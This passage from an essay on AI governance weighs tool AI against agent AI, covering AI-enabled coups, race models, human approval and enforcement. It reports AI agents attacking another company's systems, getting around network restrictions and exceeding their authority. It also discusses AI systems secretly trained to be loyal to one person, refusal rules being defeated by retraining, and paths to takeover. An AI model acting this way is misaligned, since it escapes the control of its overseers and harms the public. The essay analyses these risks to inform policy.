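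The length of the delay greatly affects the risk. Suppose ten million people use a closed model with screening that stops 99% of attempts, and *p* is one in a million without screening. The risk in the first year is then about 10%. If an open-weight model with the same capability appears after six months, and another million people run it without safeguards, the risk for that year rises to about 45%. If it appears after three months, the risk is about 57%.

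While access to a model is restricted, a government can build defences that work whatever model an attacker uses. It can prepare vaccines, repair vulnerable software and require every DNA supplier to check orders. Bostrom recommends developing protective technologies before the dangerous ones they protect against or, failing that, as soon as possible afterwards. By this measure, six months of restricted access is valuable if it is enough time to vaccinate people or secure hospital networks, but it only postpones the risk if nobody prepares.

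Governments could ban the most dangerous open-weight models, which would probably lengthen the delay. But the ban would have to cover every country with a capable developer, and it would leave even fewer people in control of the strongest AI.

### The people a coup needs

To seize a country, a would-be dictator has always needed soldiers to occupy buildings, officials to pass on orders and technicians to keep the power running. In August 1991, hardliners in Moscow tried to take over the Soviet government, but members of an elite unit declined to storm the Russian parliament building, and the coup collapsed within three days.

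Leaders need many soldiers and officials to cooperate with them, which limits their power. In their 2025 report *AI-Enabled Coups*, Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar argue that advanced AI could remove this check by letting leaders replace those people with obedient AI systems. The threat might come from a head of government, a military commander or the head of an AI company. They also warn that someone could secretly train widely used AI systems to be loyal to that person, and that a small group with exclusive access to the best AI could plan better than everyone else.

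Suppose a coup needs 20 people, and each has an 80% chance of complying. If their decisions are independent, the chance that all 20 comply is 0.8²⁰, or about 1%. If AI replaces 15 of them, the chance that the remaining five all comply is 0.8⁵, or about 33%. The plot also becomes easier to hide. If each participant has a 5% chance of exposing it, the chance of exposure is 64% with 20 participants and 23% with five.

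The protection is weaker if the plotters can choose their helpers. If they need any 20 of 25 suitable people, they have about a 62% chance of finding enough who will comply. The calculation also assumes that people decide independently, which they rarely do in a coup. A soldier who expects the rest of his unit to obey may obey out of fear, and one public refusal may encourage many others. The calculation therefore shows why the number of people matters, but we can't use it to predict how likely a real coup is to succeed.

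If enough people have access to a dangerous tool, one of them will probably misuse it. A large conspiracy is fragile for the same reason, since one of its members will probably refuse an order. But the people with access to a tool may not be the same people whose cooperation is needed to take power. A society is safer when few people can cause a catastrophe on their own and many have to cooperate before anyone can take power. Restricting access reduces the number of people who could cause a catastrophe, but it makes taking power easier if the few who keep access no longer need anyone else's cooperation.

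### Advice compared with action

A tool that only advises weakens this check less than an AI agent does. If it writes a plan for a coup, people still have to arrest the legislators. In the example, suppose that eight of the 20 people are planners, analysts and speechwriters whom an advisory tool could replace. The plotters still need the other 12, and the chance that all of them comply is about 7%. That is much worse than the 1% chance when all 20 are needed, but far better than the 33% chance when AI agents also replace most of the people who carry out the orders.

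Advice could also make the remaining people more willing to help. A tool could identify the most loyal officers and suggest what to say to the doubtful ones, and AI already persuades people in writing more effectively than expert debaters do. If such advice raised each person's chance of complying from 0.8 to 0.9, all 12 would comply about 28% of the time. That is nearly as high as the figure for agents, even though the tool takes no action.

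Comprehensive AI services would carry out bounded tasks as well as give advice. In 1989 the East German secret police employed about 90,000 full-time staff to watch about 16 million people. A service that reads messages and reports signs of dissent could replace many such employees, and each batch of messages would be a bounded task. So would guarding one building with a drone for one night. The limits on time and resources that Drexler relies on to prevent misalignment do not stop a government from ordering the same service again the next day.

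Human approval doesn't protect a country when the person giving it wants to take power. A human assistant might be horrified by an order to cancel an election, but a tool with no rules against such requests would help. A leader can also hide the plan more easily when fewer people see its parts. Even without a coup, people may gradually lose influence as competition leads firms and governments to depend less on human work.

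People who used AI to seize power could also increase the danger from misalignment. They would have to trust their AI systems with important tasks while hiding the plan from most of the people who could check those systems. If one of the systems had aims of its own, there might be nobody left to notice and stop it. This danger is smaller with tools that only advise, because they can't seize control of anything directly, but plotters in a hurry might not limit themselves to such tools.

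### Ways to limit the few

When control is divided, no one can use the most dangerous capabilities alone. Suppose five bodies, including a court and a committee of the legislature, vote on whether an agency may use a restricted tool. Each body judges wrongly 10% of the time, and their mistakes are independent. The table compares three voting rules.

| Approval required from | Harmful request goes through | Good request fails |
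|---|---|---|
| Any one body | 41% | 0.001% |
| Three of the five | 0.9% | 0.9% |
| All five | 0.001% | 41% |

The unilateralist's curse applies if one body's approval is enough, since a single mistaken approval lets a harmful use go ahead. Giving each body a veto lets a single mistaken refusal block a vaccine during an epidemic, which Bostrom and his co-authors treat as another form of the curse. A majority rule keeps both kinds of mistake rare, though a country might still require unanimity for the few uses that could end democratic government.

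These figures hold only if the bodies judge independently. If the president appoints all five, the president may control all five votes. The restriction must be technical as well as legal, because an agency that holds a complete copy of the model can ignore the vote. One solution is to split the access key among different organisations, so that the system won't run until enough of them agree. Even then, soldiers could force the key holders to cooperate, so the protection still depends partly on whether soldiers would obey an order to do so.

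Logging leaves a record of who asked for what. If people with privileged access know an independent auditor will read their requests, they may not dare to ask for help with a coup. But auditors who read the records once a month won't stop a coup that takes two days. Users must not be able to erase the records, and some requests need to trigger an immediate warning to people outside the organisation.

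Keeping records of ordinary people's requests is also risky, because a government could search them for critics, journalists and members of the opposition. It therefore makes sense to keep detailed records of the small group with the most dangerous capabilities and collect much less about everyone else. This gives up some safety, since detailed records of all users would also help the police find a terrorist.

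Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar recommend rules under which AI systems refuse to help with coups, and tests to confirm that the systems follow those rules and have no secret loyalties. If such rules work, they restore something like a soldier's ability to refuse orders. If a thousand copies of a system all refuse to arrest the legislature, the plotters have to find people to do it. But the copies' refusals are not independent, because anyone who finds a way around the rule in one copy, or retrains the model, defeats it in all of them.

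"Lawful use" is also a weaker limit than it sounds. In March 1933, the German parliament passed a law that let Hitler's government make laws without parliament. Members voted while armed Nazi supporters surrounded them, but the government could present the result as legal. An AI system that only followed current law might have helped enforce everything that followed. A better rule would name specific acts, such as cancelling elections or arresting legislators, and require outside approval for them even if current law allows them. The system would then refuse some orders from the government it serves, so somebody other than that government has to write the rule and protect it from changes.

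Sharing access among institutions reduces the power of any one of them. Courts, opposition parties, newspapers and universities could use their own copies of an advisory tool to examine the government's plans and look for signs of a plot. Suppose 50 institutions each give 100 people access. If *p* is one in a million, the combined misuse risk from these 5,000 users is about 0.5% a year, or about 5% over a decade. That risk is hard to accept if each catastrophe could kill millions. But the institutions can watch the government with tools that analyse budgets, laws and military orders, and they don't need the one that redesigns viruses.

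## Competition and the pressure to turn tools into agents

Suppose two companies are designing vaccines against the same virus, and scientists at each must approve every experiment that an AI system proposes. These reviews add six weeks. If one company let its system choose and order the experiments, it would probably finish first and take most of the market. Its rival knows this, so it has a reason to drop the reviews first. Both companies might prefer that scientists stay in charge everywhere, but neither can ensure this alone. Keeping people as decision-makers is therefore a coordination problem, which armies and governments also face.

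The problem gets harder the more human approval slows an organisation down. If the delay is small, most organisations will probably keep requiring approval because it is prudent. If the delay would make them lose to competitors, a plan that relies on tools also needs somebody to stop everyone else from using agents.

### Gwern's case for agents

The writer Gwern Branwen argues in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* that a world of tool AIs would be unstable because agents would be better at both acting and thinking.

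The argument about acting starts from Amdahl's law, the rule in computing that the slowest step limits the speed of the whole process. If a human accounts for half the delay in a trading system, no improvement to the software can make trading more than twice as fast. The pressure to remove the human also grows as the AI improves. Suppose an AI system takes ten hours to write a plan and officials take two hours to review it. Skipping the review saves a sixth of the time. If the system becomes a hundred times faster, it writes the plan in six minutes, and skipping the review makes the whole process 21 times faster.

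Chess shows how the human contribution can shrink. In "advanced chess", where people play with computer help, grandmasters at first chose most of the moves and used the program to catch blunders. Later, the program suggested moves, and players still helped considerably by choosing among them. Gwern writes that from around 2007, victories increasingly came from human mistakes that the opposing program could exploit, including clicks on the wrong square. People now mostly prepare the program's openings before the game.

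Gwern also points out that customers rarely want advice for its own sake. A driver, for example, wants directions only in order to reach a destination. The If Anyone Builds It page *Aren’t AIs just tools?*, which accompanies a book on AI risk, similarly explains that developers are building agents deliberately, because doing so makes business sense and users want agents.

Agents can also have an advantage in thinking, because a system that can choose what to look at next often learns much faster than one that has to accept the data it gets. Suppose a laboratory wants to find the dose at which a drug becomes toxic, somewhere between 0 and 1,000 milligrams. Testing doses at random takes roughly a thousand tests to find it to within about a milligram. Always testing the middle of the remaining range takes only ten, because each result halves the range. Gwern finds the same advantage throughout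 machine learning. AlphaGo, the program that beat the best human players at Go, first learned to predict the moves in human games, but it became superhuman by playing against itself and exploring positions that no human game contained.

Gwern adds a short proof that agents can't perform worse than tools. An agent can always choose to only answer questions, so it should match any tool when actions are useless and beat it when they help. Gwern notes that this assumes the agent has enough data to learn when to stop acting. The proof also covers only task performance, whereas the main purpose of human approval is to prevent rare disasters.

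The learning argument is more limited than the speed argument. Gwern gives good reason to expect developers to train systems by letting them act, but this doesn't require customers to use the finished systems as agents. AlphaGo had to choose moves to learn, but under Drexler's separation of development from use, its developers could have released the finished program as an adviser that suggests moves to a human player. Large language models, by contrast, learned mostly from text they did not choose. The pressure on customers to use agents comes mainly from speed and convenience.

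Even a tool that only gives honest advice can add to the pressure. *Tools want to become agents* points out that the best plan for reaching a goal uses every available resource well, including the AI system itself. If the health ministry asks for the fastest way to end an epidemic, the correct answer may be to let the planning tool run the laboratories, and the minister could turn the tool into an agent by approving that plan.

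### Drexler on tactics and strategy

Drexler accepts part of this argument. He grants that competition will drive people to hand decisions over to AI systems when those systems decide better than people do, taking speed and quality together. He expects this in what he calls tactical tasks, such as guiding missiles and trading shares.

He thinks strategic decisions are different because they guide action over a long period, the stakes are higher, and people may disagree about what counts as success. Quality matters more than speed in these decisions, so leaders can keep the final choice and still respond quickly to events. For example, the United States has revised its nuclear strategy over decades, but the strategy provides for an immediate counterattack.

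Drexler also thinks leaders have a selfish reason to keep their authority. As they hand over higher-level decisions, they take on more risk and gain less, because the system can already give them its best options. He expects senior decision-makers to stay in charge unless somebody more powerful removes them.

Drexler's argument is convincing about a president choosing a defence policy, but it leaves gaps. Many tactical decisions can together settle a strategic question. If each of two armies lets AI systems decide when to fire on approaching drones, the systems may start a war that neither government chose. To allow for quick responses, Drexler suggests that strategies could explicitly permit great flexibility in extraordinary circumstances. This has a similar weakness, because a general might approve a plan in January that leaves an AI system to decide in June what counts as an attack.

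Drexler's argument still has a gap, because leaders' interest in keeping their own authority doesn't extend to anyone else's. A chief executive may insist on making the final decision while replacing with AI every manager who used to question proposals before they reached the top. The argument therefore gives the most protection to a few people at the top. Even they can lose their positions, since, as Ngo argued, a firm has little reason to keep an executive who can't improve on an AI's strategy.

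### A race between two firms

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents a simple mathematical model of how rivals give up safety. Several teams compete to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a random capability *c* between 0 and *μ* and chooses a safety level *s* between 0 and 1. The team with the highest *c* − *s* wins, so precautions slow a team down. The winner's AI succeeds with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster.

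A team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0, whoever causes it. It values a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* measures hostility. At *e* = 0 the team doesn't mind who wins, and at *e* = 1 it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

Armstrong and colleagues meant their model to cover safety precautions of all kinds. Human approval fits the model if it takes time and catches dangerous proposals, so *s* can stand for the share of important decisions that wait for approval. Suppose two firms are as hostile to each other as possible (*e* = 1), neither knows its own capability or its rival's, and *μ* = 1. Both begin by sending 80% of important decisions to people.

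Suppose one firm considers cutting approval from 80% to 79% of decisions. Its chance of winning rises by about one percentage point, and a win is worth 0.8 to it, so it gains 0.8 points. But the cut also adds one point to the risk of disaster whenever the firm wins, and it would have won half the time anyway, so it loses 0.5 points. The firm gains overall, and the other firm reasons the same way. They keep cutting until approval covers only 50% of decisions, where the gain and the loss from another cut are equal. The probability of disaster is then 50%, and each firm's expected payoff is 0.25, half of what it would have been if both had kept full approval.

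For *n* firms, the equilibrium safety level in this version of the model is *μ*/(*ne*), capped at 1. In the table, *μ* is fixed at 1.

| Firms | Hostility (*e*) | Decisions that wait for approval | Probability of disaster |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.5 | 100% | 0% |
| 2 | 1 | 50% | 50% |
| 3 | 0.5 | 67% | 33% |
| 3 | 1 | 33% | 67% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 40% | 60% |
| 5 | 1 | 20% | 80% |

More rivals raise the risk because each firm is less likely to win, so it has less to lose from making its own AI more dangerous, while the boost from cutting safety stays the same. Hostility also raises the risk because a firm will accept more danger to stop a rival it hates from winning. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) warns that officials could come to tolerate a double-digit risk of losing control of AI if falling behind a rival seemed unacceptable.

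Gwern and Drexler disagree largely about *μ*, the size of differences in ability between firms relative to the advantage a firm gets by dropping precautions. In share trading, even a one-second review may lose the deal, so *μ* is close to zero and firms keep almost no human approval. If reviewing a five-year strategy puts a firm at very little disadvantage, *μ* is large, and even two fully hostile firms keep complete approval once it reaches 2. Gwern could therefore be right about fast decisions and Drexler about slow ones. If AI shortens the time in which rivals can act, more decisions will become like share trading.

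Armstrong and colleagues also found, to their surprise, that knowing more about capabilities can increase the risk of disaster. When both firms know exactly how capable each is, the leader can take precautions only in proportion to its lead without losing the race. In the fully hostile two-firm case with *μ* = 1, the average risk rises from 50% to 67%. Inspectors monitoring a race might therefore do better to publish whether each firm follows the rules without revealing how close the firms are.

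A danger that everyone shares may not stop a race. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) presents a model in which rivals race no matter how large the possible catastrophe is. If a company expects to suffer the same catastrophe whether it or its rival causes it, the catastrophe counts equally against racing and waiting, so the company decides based on the prize. This is more pessimistic than the model of Armstrong and colleagues, in which a company can make its own victory safer.

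But governments and firms may be wrong about their own interests. In *Against racing to AGI*, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) reject the common view that racing is each country's best choice whatever the other does. They argue that advocates of racing may overestimate its benefits, and that racing makes an opponent more likely to race. If one side's restraint would lead the other to slow down, both can do better by waiting. Whether the other side would slow down is partly an empirical question.

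### What AI agents already do

*How are AI agents used?* (Stein, 2026) measured the move from advice to action by studying the add-on programs that let AI agents reach other software. These programs are also called tools, but they are almost the opposite of tool AI. Some only help an agent read or analyse data, while others let it take actions such as editing a file, sending an email or transferring money. Stein collected 177,436 such programs created between November 2024 and February 2026. Over that period, the action programs' share of use rose from 27% to 65%.

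Much of the growth came from general-purpose programs that let an agent operate a web browser or a whole computer. Software work accounted for 90% of downloads. Most of the programs that let agents take action were for moderate-stakes tasks, such as editing files, but financial transactions were a fast-growing exception.

Stein estimated use from downloads and could not see whether anyone ran the programs. The figures also don't show how often a person had to approve the agent's actions, which depends on each user's settings. A programmer may, for example, confirm every edit or turn confirmation off. The study is therefore good evidence that people want AI that can act, as Gwern expected, but it doesn't measure how many have stopped checking what it does.

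AI developers say their systems now do some of their research. In a September 2026 post on measuring the pace of AI development, Anthropic said that its AI system Claude "leads" 26% of the company's AI research and development, up from under 1% in February. People still supervised this work, and Anthropic's own models produced the ratings. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) announced that the company had built an "automated research intern" that can do well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled person a few days, though people still set the research priorities. According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* (2026), more than half of the successful tasks lasting four to eight hours still needed a human to intervene.

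So far, this looks like the division of labour Drexler predicted, with machines performing the steps and people choosing the direction. But the share of work that machines lead rose from under 1% to 26% in half a year. If it kept rising at a similar pace, staff would soon be choosing among research directions whose details no person had worked on. They would still have the authority to decide, but less and less knowledge of their own to base their decisions on.

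### Pledges and pauses

Anthropic used to promise to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards, but it dropped this promise from its safety policy in February 2026. Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. This resembles the race model with known capabilities, in which the leader's caution depends on the size of its lead. A pledge that depends on having a lead does the least good in a close race, when the pressure to take risks is greatest.

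OpenAI, on the other hand, paused or delayed work on its models several times during 2026 while its competitors carried on. *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that OpenAI paused part of its training for two weeks after its agents attacked another company's systems in July, and that it held back its largest planned training run until late August. After another agent got around its network restrictions in September, OpenAI announced a wider pause covering training, testing and use of its most capable models with access to other software. It said it would resume training only when it was confident in additional safeguards. Reuters reported in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026) that the company had also shelved the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which had not reliably stayed within the limits of its authority.

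These pauses are evidence against the bleakest version of the race argument, in which competition keeps any company from stopping. But OpenAI stopped after visible failures that threatened its business, and an agent that exceeds its authority is a poor product. A company has much less reason to pause when an agent works well and most of the remaining danger falls on other people. OpenAI was also trying to make its agents obey limits, and did not promise to return to systems that only advise.

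Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed three responses to the coordination problem in his essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published on 12 September. He wanted outside evaluators to work inside AI companies, the industry to coordinate its pace, and governments to cooperate globally. Anthropic immediately committed to the outside evaluators, and OpenAI's head, Sam Altman, promised to do the same, but neither company could coordinate the industry's pace alone. A few days later, Meta's Mark Zuckerberg implied that an industry-wide slowdown wasn't necessary, according to ETV Bharat's *Zuckerberg Says Meta Delayed Muse AI Launch Over Safety Concerns* (2026).

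On 29 September, Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chip company Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, agreeing to four layers of safety controls and audits. Gan (2026) points out in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* that the accord includes no penalties and no limit on how fast companies develop AI. Audits may persuade a company to take more care, but each company still gains as much as before from arriving first.

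Gan's model estimates how much a speed limit might reduce the chance of catastrophe. Three companies each decide how much of their computing power to spend on making AI more capable. Each gets the full benefit of arriving earlier but bears only part of the danger that its speed adds. When they race, they pass through the most dangerous stage of development in 18 months, with a 75% chance of catastrophe. Under a common rule chosen to maximise their joint payoff, that stage takes 69 months and the chance of catastrophe falls to 4.1%. If every company instead had to spend a quarter of its computing power on safety research, up from 5%, but could otherwise race, the chance would still be 53.6%.

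The 18 months and the 75% come from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and Gan set the strength of the competition so that the companies in the model would race that fast. The figures therefore don't measure how dangerous the real race is. Gan compares policies within that one scenario. In the model, if a single company adopts the slower pace, its rivals slow down only partly, so the industry gets much less of the benefit than it would under a common rule.

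Gan also finds that companies would slow to the coordinated pace if all of them published every discovery immediately, because none could get ahead. In practice, companies would publish late or hold something back. Publication would also give the discoveries to people who want to misuse them, so slowing the race this way could increase the risk from wide access.

### The United States and China

A common rule within one country would not remove the pressure from abroad. In September 2026, President Trump and President Xi agreed to hold regular talks on the risks and benefits of AI and to set up a channel for warning each other about serious incidents. ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes the two announcements, which are almost identical except that the American one uses "super intelligence", Trump's preferred name for AI, where the Chinese one uses "AI".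 In both, the governments promised another exchange in or by November.

The talks continued that month. The American treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said the two countries expected to share methods for testing advanced models before release and for "keeping human judgment firmly in command of this technology", according to *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026) by Sputnik, a Russian state outlet. The two presidents met in Shenzhen on 19 November. The next day, Bessent said they had agreed that people should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026).

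Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026) quotes Bessent more fully, as saying that AI should not be "autonomous for major military actions". This is close to Drexler's division, since "major" seems to leave room for machines to make smaller tactical decisions. Each government can also decide which actions are major. The Chinese state news agency Xinhua gave a more general account, in which Xi called on both countries to keep AI under human control. Neither statement includes a way for one country to check what the other's army does.

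On the day of the meeting, Trump told other Pacific leaders that the United States opposed "any form of globalist regulation" that would control or stifle the technology, according to Asianet Newsable's *Trump Opposes Global Superintelligence Regulations at APEC Meeting*. The two governments also still disagreed over American limits on advanced AI chip sales. Observers expected the presidents to meet again in Miami in December, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*.

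A warning channel could prevent a war that begins with a misunderstanding, such as one side mistaking a runaway agent for a deliberate attack. Regular talks may also reduce the hostility in the race model, and with two rivals even a modest reduction helps. Neither measure removes the incentive to drop human approval. At the end of November, both countries had publicly endorsed human control, but neither had accepted a limit the other could inspect.

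### Enforcing a tools-only rule

In *Engineering the future*, a chapter of his essay *Keep the Future Human*, the physicist Anthony Aguirre sets out one of the more detailed plans for such limits. He would prohibit AI systems that combine high autonomy, broad generality and superhuman capability, at least until people can build them safely. Systems with one or two of these features would remain legal, with stricter controls on the more powerful ones. People would make the key decisions, and any part of a system that acted by itself would need a stated probability of failure and a good reason to believe that figure. Engineers already have to provide such figures in other industries where accidents can kill.

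Aguirre would limit the computing power developers may use and build security mechanisms into AI chips to help enforce the limit. This is practical because training the most capable models takes huge numbers of specialised chips, which are hard to hide. But governments would have to keep lowering the limit. If better methods each year doubled what developers could achieve with the same computation, a fixed limit would allow systems eight times as strong after three years.

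A limit on computing power restricts how capable an agent can be, but it doesn't stop people from running one. Since the same model can serve as a tool or an agent, a country could break a tools-only rule without building anything a satellite could see. It could change a few settings and give the model passwords to other systems.

Liability could give firms a reason to keep requiring approval even when nobody checks. Elsewhere in the essay, Aguirre proposes strict liability for the most dangerous combinations of autonomy, generality and capability, so that developers would pay for harm even if nobody could prove carelessness. Suppose dropping approval earns a firm an extra $30 million a year and adds a 1% chance of an accident that does $5 billion of damage. If victims can prove carelessness in one case in five, the firm expects to pay $10 million a year, so it drops approval. Under strict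 liability it expects to pay $50 million, so it keeps approval. Strict liability won't restrain an army, which is hard to sue, or a firm that expects to go bankrupt if it loses the race.

Inspectors would need several kinds of evidence to detect a breach. Electricity use and chip sales could reveal undeclared data centres. Stein shows that governments can watch which add-on programs become popular, and suggests using this to track agents that handle money, though private programs don't appear in public collections. Approval records could also reveal a breach. If one employee approved 5,000 actions in an hour, she spent less than a second on each, and the firm was in effect running an agent. Companies can forge records, so a tools-only rule would also depend on employees who were willing to report their employer and protected from punishment for doing so.

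Inspectors have to detect cheating quickly relative to how fast a cheat can gain an advantage. Suppose they visit every month and each visit has a 20% chance of uncovering a hidden agent. They would have a 74% chance of finding it within six months but only 49% within three. In Gan's full-speed scenario, the second half of the capability gain takes about three months. For a 95% chance of catching the agent in that time, each visit would need a 63% chance of finding it.

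Governments might do better with a narrower rule, enforced at the point where an action takes effect. A bank could refuse any large transfer that a named person hasn't signed, whatever kind of AI had proposed it. Power companies and DNA suppliers could do the same for their most dangerous operations. The rule would leave most agents legal, and it would still depend on people reading what they sign. But it would be much easier to check, because the bank sees every transfer it makes and doesn't have to know what is running on the customer's computers.

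Aguirre thinks tool AI is probably manageable if people have the will and can coordinate, but he admits that they could fail. He argues that people would lose fairly little by waiting, since tools could provide most of the benefits and more powerful systems could still be built later. This is a good reason for all countries to wait together, but it is less persuasive to a government that expects its rival to cheat.

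### Authority without influence

Even a rule that everyone obeyed might leave people with only formal control. Jan Kulveit, Raymond Douglas and colleagues argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) that people could lose control of society without a coup or a sudden AI takeover. Economies, governments and cultures serve human interests partly because people vote, shop and complain, but also because they need people to work, pay taxes, fight and create. If AI does more of this work, these systems have less need to serve people, even if no law changes.

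Suppose half of a government's revenue comes from wages. If half the workers go on strike, the government loses a quarter of its income and has to listen. Once AI companies provide most of the revenue and wages provide only a tenth, the same strike costs the government 5% of its income. Citizens can still vote, but they have less economic leverage to back up their votes. The companies can threaten to leave, and may use some of their wealth to influence what voters hear.

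Competition drives this process too. A firm that keeps expensive human workers loses customers, and a government that protects such firms may fall behind its neighbours. People with less economic power also have less influence over the laws that might restore it, so the losses can reinforce one another. Kulveit and colleagues think the result could become irreversible and amount to an existential catastrophe.

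The outcome isn't inevitable, because some governments serve their citizens well without depending much on their taxes. Norway remained a democracy after it discovered oil in 1969, and saved much of the revenue for the public. But it already had strong democratic institutions, and most of its people still had to work. A country in which AI did nearly all the work would be a more extreme case, with no close precedent.

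Requiring human approval slows the loss of influence only if refusing can change the outcome. Over ten years, the health ministry might let its epidemiologists retire, close the office that wrote its own plans and come to rely on services that only two companies provide. The minister would still sign every plan. If she rejected one, the companies would offer her another based on the same assumptions, and nobody at the ministry could write an alternative. The ministry could find out how dependent it had become by running without the services for a week, as hospitals practise for power cuts.

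## Whether existing institutions can keep up

Even a ministry that keeps all its competence can fail if new hazards arrive faster than it can deal with them. Tool AI leaves the handling of these hazards to existing institutions, most of which were designed for technologies that changed more slowly.

To deal with a hazard, institutions have to notice it, decide what to do, enforce the decision and correct any mistakes. Suppose an AI service used in hospitals starts recommending doses that are too high for small children. Someone has to connect a few odd deaths in different hospitals with the service. An authority has to decide what the service's maker must change, and inspectors have to check that the maker has changed it. If the new rule leaves children waiting in pain for treatment, someone has to find that out and rewrite the rule.

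Suppose an institution has to notice a problem, decide what to do and enforce the decision. If each step independently succeeds 80% of the time, all three succeed only about 51% of the time. Perfecting one step raises this to 64%, while repairing half of the failures raises it to about 76%. Correction is therefore very valuable, but it only works if people survive the first failure and can still learn from it.

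### Arrival rate and response time

New hazards keep arriving while an institution is still working on old ones. If it deals with them as fast as they arrive, the average number waiting is

hazards awaiting a response = arrival rate × response time.

This is Little's law, from the mathematics of queues. If two new hazards appear each year and each takes three years to deal with, six are unresolved at any time. If AI makes hazards arrive ten times as fast, sixty are unresolved. To get back to six, institutions would have to deal with each one in about four months.

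The length of the queue matters because a hazard can do damage while it is in the queue. If each hazard independently has a 1% chance a year of causing a catastrophe, the yearly risk of at least one catastrophe is about 6% with six hazards and about 45% with sixty.

Speeding up one function doesn't help much. Suppose the three years consist of six months to notice a hazard, eighteen months to decide and a year to enforce. If institutions noticed hazards instantly, the backlog would still be fifty hazards, and if they also decided instantly, it would be twenty.

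The formula also assumes that the institution has enough staff. If twenty hazards arrive each year and a regulator can finish only five responses, its backlog grows by fifteen a year. But one response can cover many hazards. For example, a rule that makes every DNA supplier check its orders works against all the AI models that might help someone design a virus. The arrival rate should therefore count only hazards that need a new response.

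Software security has already had a jump of roughly this size. The 2026 Singapore Consensus on AI safety research (Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues) reports that new AI models abruptly increased the number of real vulnerabilities found in some critical software by more than 1,000%. Software makers can deal with most of these through the same process of writing and installing patches, but they need to do it much faster. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Five Eyes cyber security agencies statement* (2026) warns that AI is shortening the time between the discovery of a flaw and its exploitation, so assumptions about risk can go out of date in months. Attack timelines are shrinking from days to hours, according to official Australian advice described in iTnews' *Gov urges agencies to fix security basics before buying into frontier AI*.

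No legislature can respond in hours, so defences against a threat that fast have to be in place already. The Australian advice was therefore to fix long-neglected security basics. According to the same advice, agencies don't need the most advanced AI models to stay protected.

### Four earlier hazards

The history of other dangerous technologies gives some idea of when institutions respond well. The ratings in this table are rough judgements.

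| | Commercial aviation | Ozone loss | Nuclear weapons | 2008 financial crisis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Noticing | Strong | Strong | Mixed, often secret | Weak |
| Deciding | Usually quick | Slow, then quick | Mixed | Late |
| Enforcing | Strong | Strong | Weak between rivals | Mixed |
| Correcting | Strong | Strong | Mixed | Weakened with time |
| Was harm visible? | Yes | Yes, to scientists | Rarely | Mostly at the end |
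| Was it repeated? | Yes | It was continuous | Only as near misses | Decades apart |
| Was it survivable? | Yes, for society | Yes, if countries acted | Not in a full war | Yes |

In June 1956 two airliners collided over the Grand Canyon, killing all 128 people on board. Two years later Congress created a single federal agency to control American airspace. After each later crash, investigators examined the wreckage and regulators could order changes to every aircraft of the same type. Since 1976, American pilots have been able to report their own mistakes in confidence to NASA, which has no power to punish them. The MIT statistician Arnold Barnett and Jan Reig Torra calculated that the worldwide risk of death fell from one in 350,000 passenger boardings in 1968–77 to one in 13.7 million in 2018–22.

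Even so, aviation regulators sometimes decide badly. After a Boeing 737 MAX crashed off Indonesia in October 2018, killing 189 people, the American regulator estimated that the fleet might have about fifteen more fatal crashes over its lifetime if nothing changed. It let the fleet keep flying while Boeing worked on a fix. Less than five months later, another 737 MAX crashed in Ethiopia, killing 157 people.

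The protection of the ozone layer is the best evidence that governments can act before a disaster. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland warned that chlorofluorocarbons, gases used in spray cans and refrigerators, would destroy ozone high in the atmosphere. British scientists reported a severe seasonal loss of ozone over Antarctica in 1985, and countries signed the Montreal Protocol in 1987. The treaty restricted trade with countries that stayed out and let members tighten the limits as evidence improved. Members later set up a fund to help poorer countries comply, and they have now phased out about 99% of the chemicals the treaty controls. In 2018 scientists found that emissions of one banned gas were rising. Other scientists traced much of the increase to eastern China, and emissions soon fell again.

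This success had advantages that AI governance may lack. A few companies made most of the chemicals and could develop substitutes. Instruments anywhere in the world could detect cheating, whereas a country can turn a tool into an agent without visible signs. Governments could also take thirteen years after the first warning to agree on a treaty without catastrophe.

Institutions that manage nuclear weapons have to learn from near misses, because they can't allow the worst outcome to happen even once. Washington and Moscow agreed to set up a direct communications link in June 1963, eight months after the Cuban missile crisis. In November 1979, a training scenario caused American computers to display a large Soviet attack, and seven months later a faulty chip set off another false alarm. In September 1983, a Soviet satellite system reported five American missiles on their way. The duty officer,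 Stanislav Petrov, correctly judged it a false alarm, but the public heard about it only in the 1990s. Engineers fixed each of these faults after it appeared.

No country has used a nuclear weapon in war since 1945, but this record is weaker evidence of safety than it seems. If the risk of nuclear war had been 1% every year, the chance of avoiding one for 81 years would still have been about 44%. People also can't study cases in which a false alarm started a full nuclear war, because few would have survived.

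Before the 2008 financial crisis, some officials noticed part of the danger but lacked the power to act on it. In 1998 Brooksley Born, who led the American commodity futures regulator, asked whether privately traded derivatives needed more supervision. Derivatives are contracts whose value depends on something else, such as a bundle of mortgages. Other senior officials opposed her, and in 2000 Congress exempted most of these contracts from regulation. In September 2008 the insurer AIG could not cover its losses on derivatives, and the Federal Reserve agreed to lend it up to $85 billion.

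Congress passed the Dodd–Frank Act, a major financial reform, in July 2010. Five years later, regulators had finished less than two-thirds of the roughly 390 rules it called for. In 2018 Congress loosened the requirements for medium-sized banks. One beneficiary, Silicon Valley Bank, collapsed in 2023. Financial crises are survivable and they recur, but they are far enough apart for people to forget why they wanted the rules.

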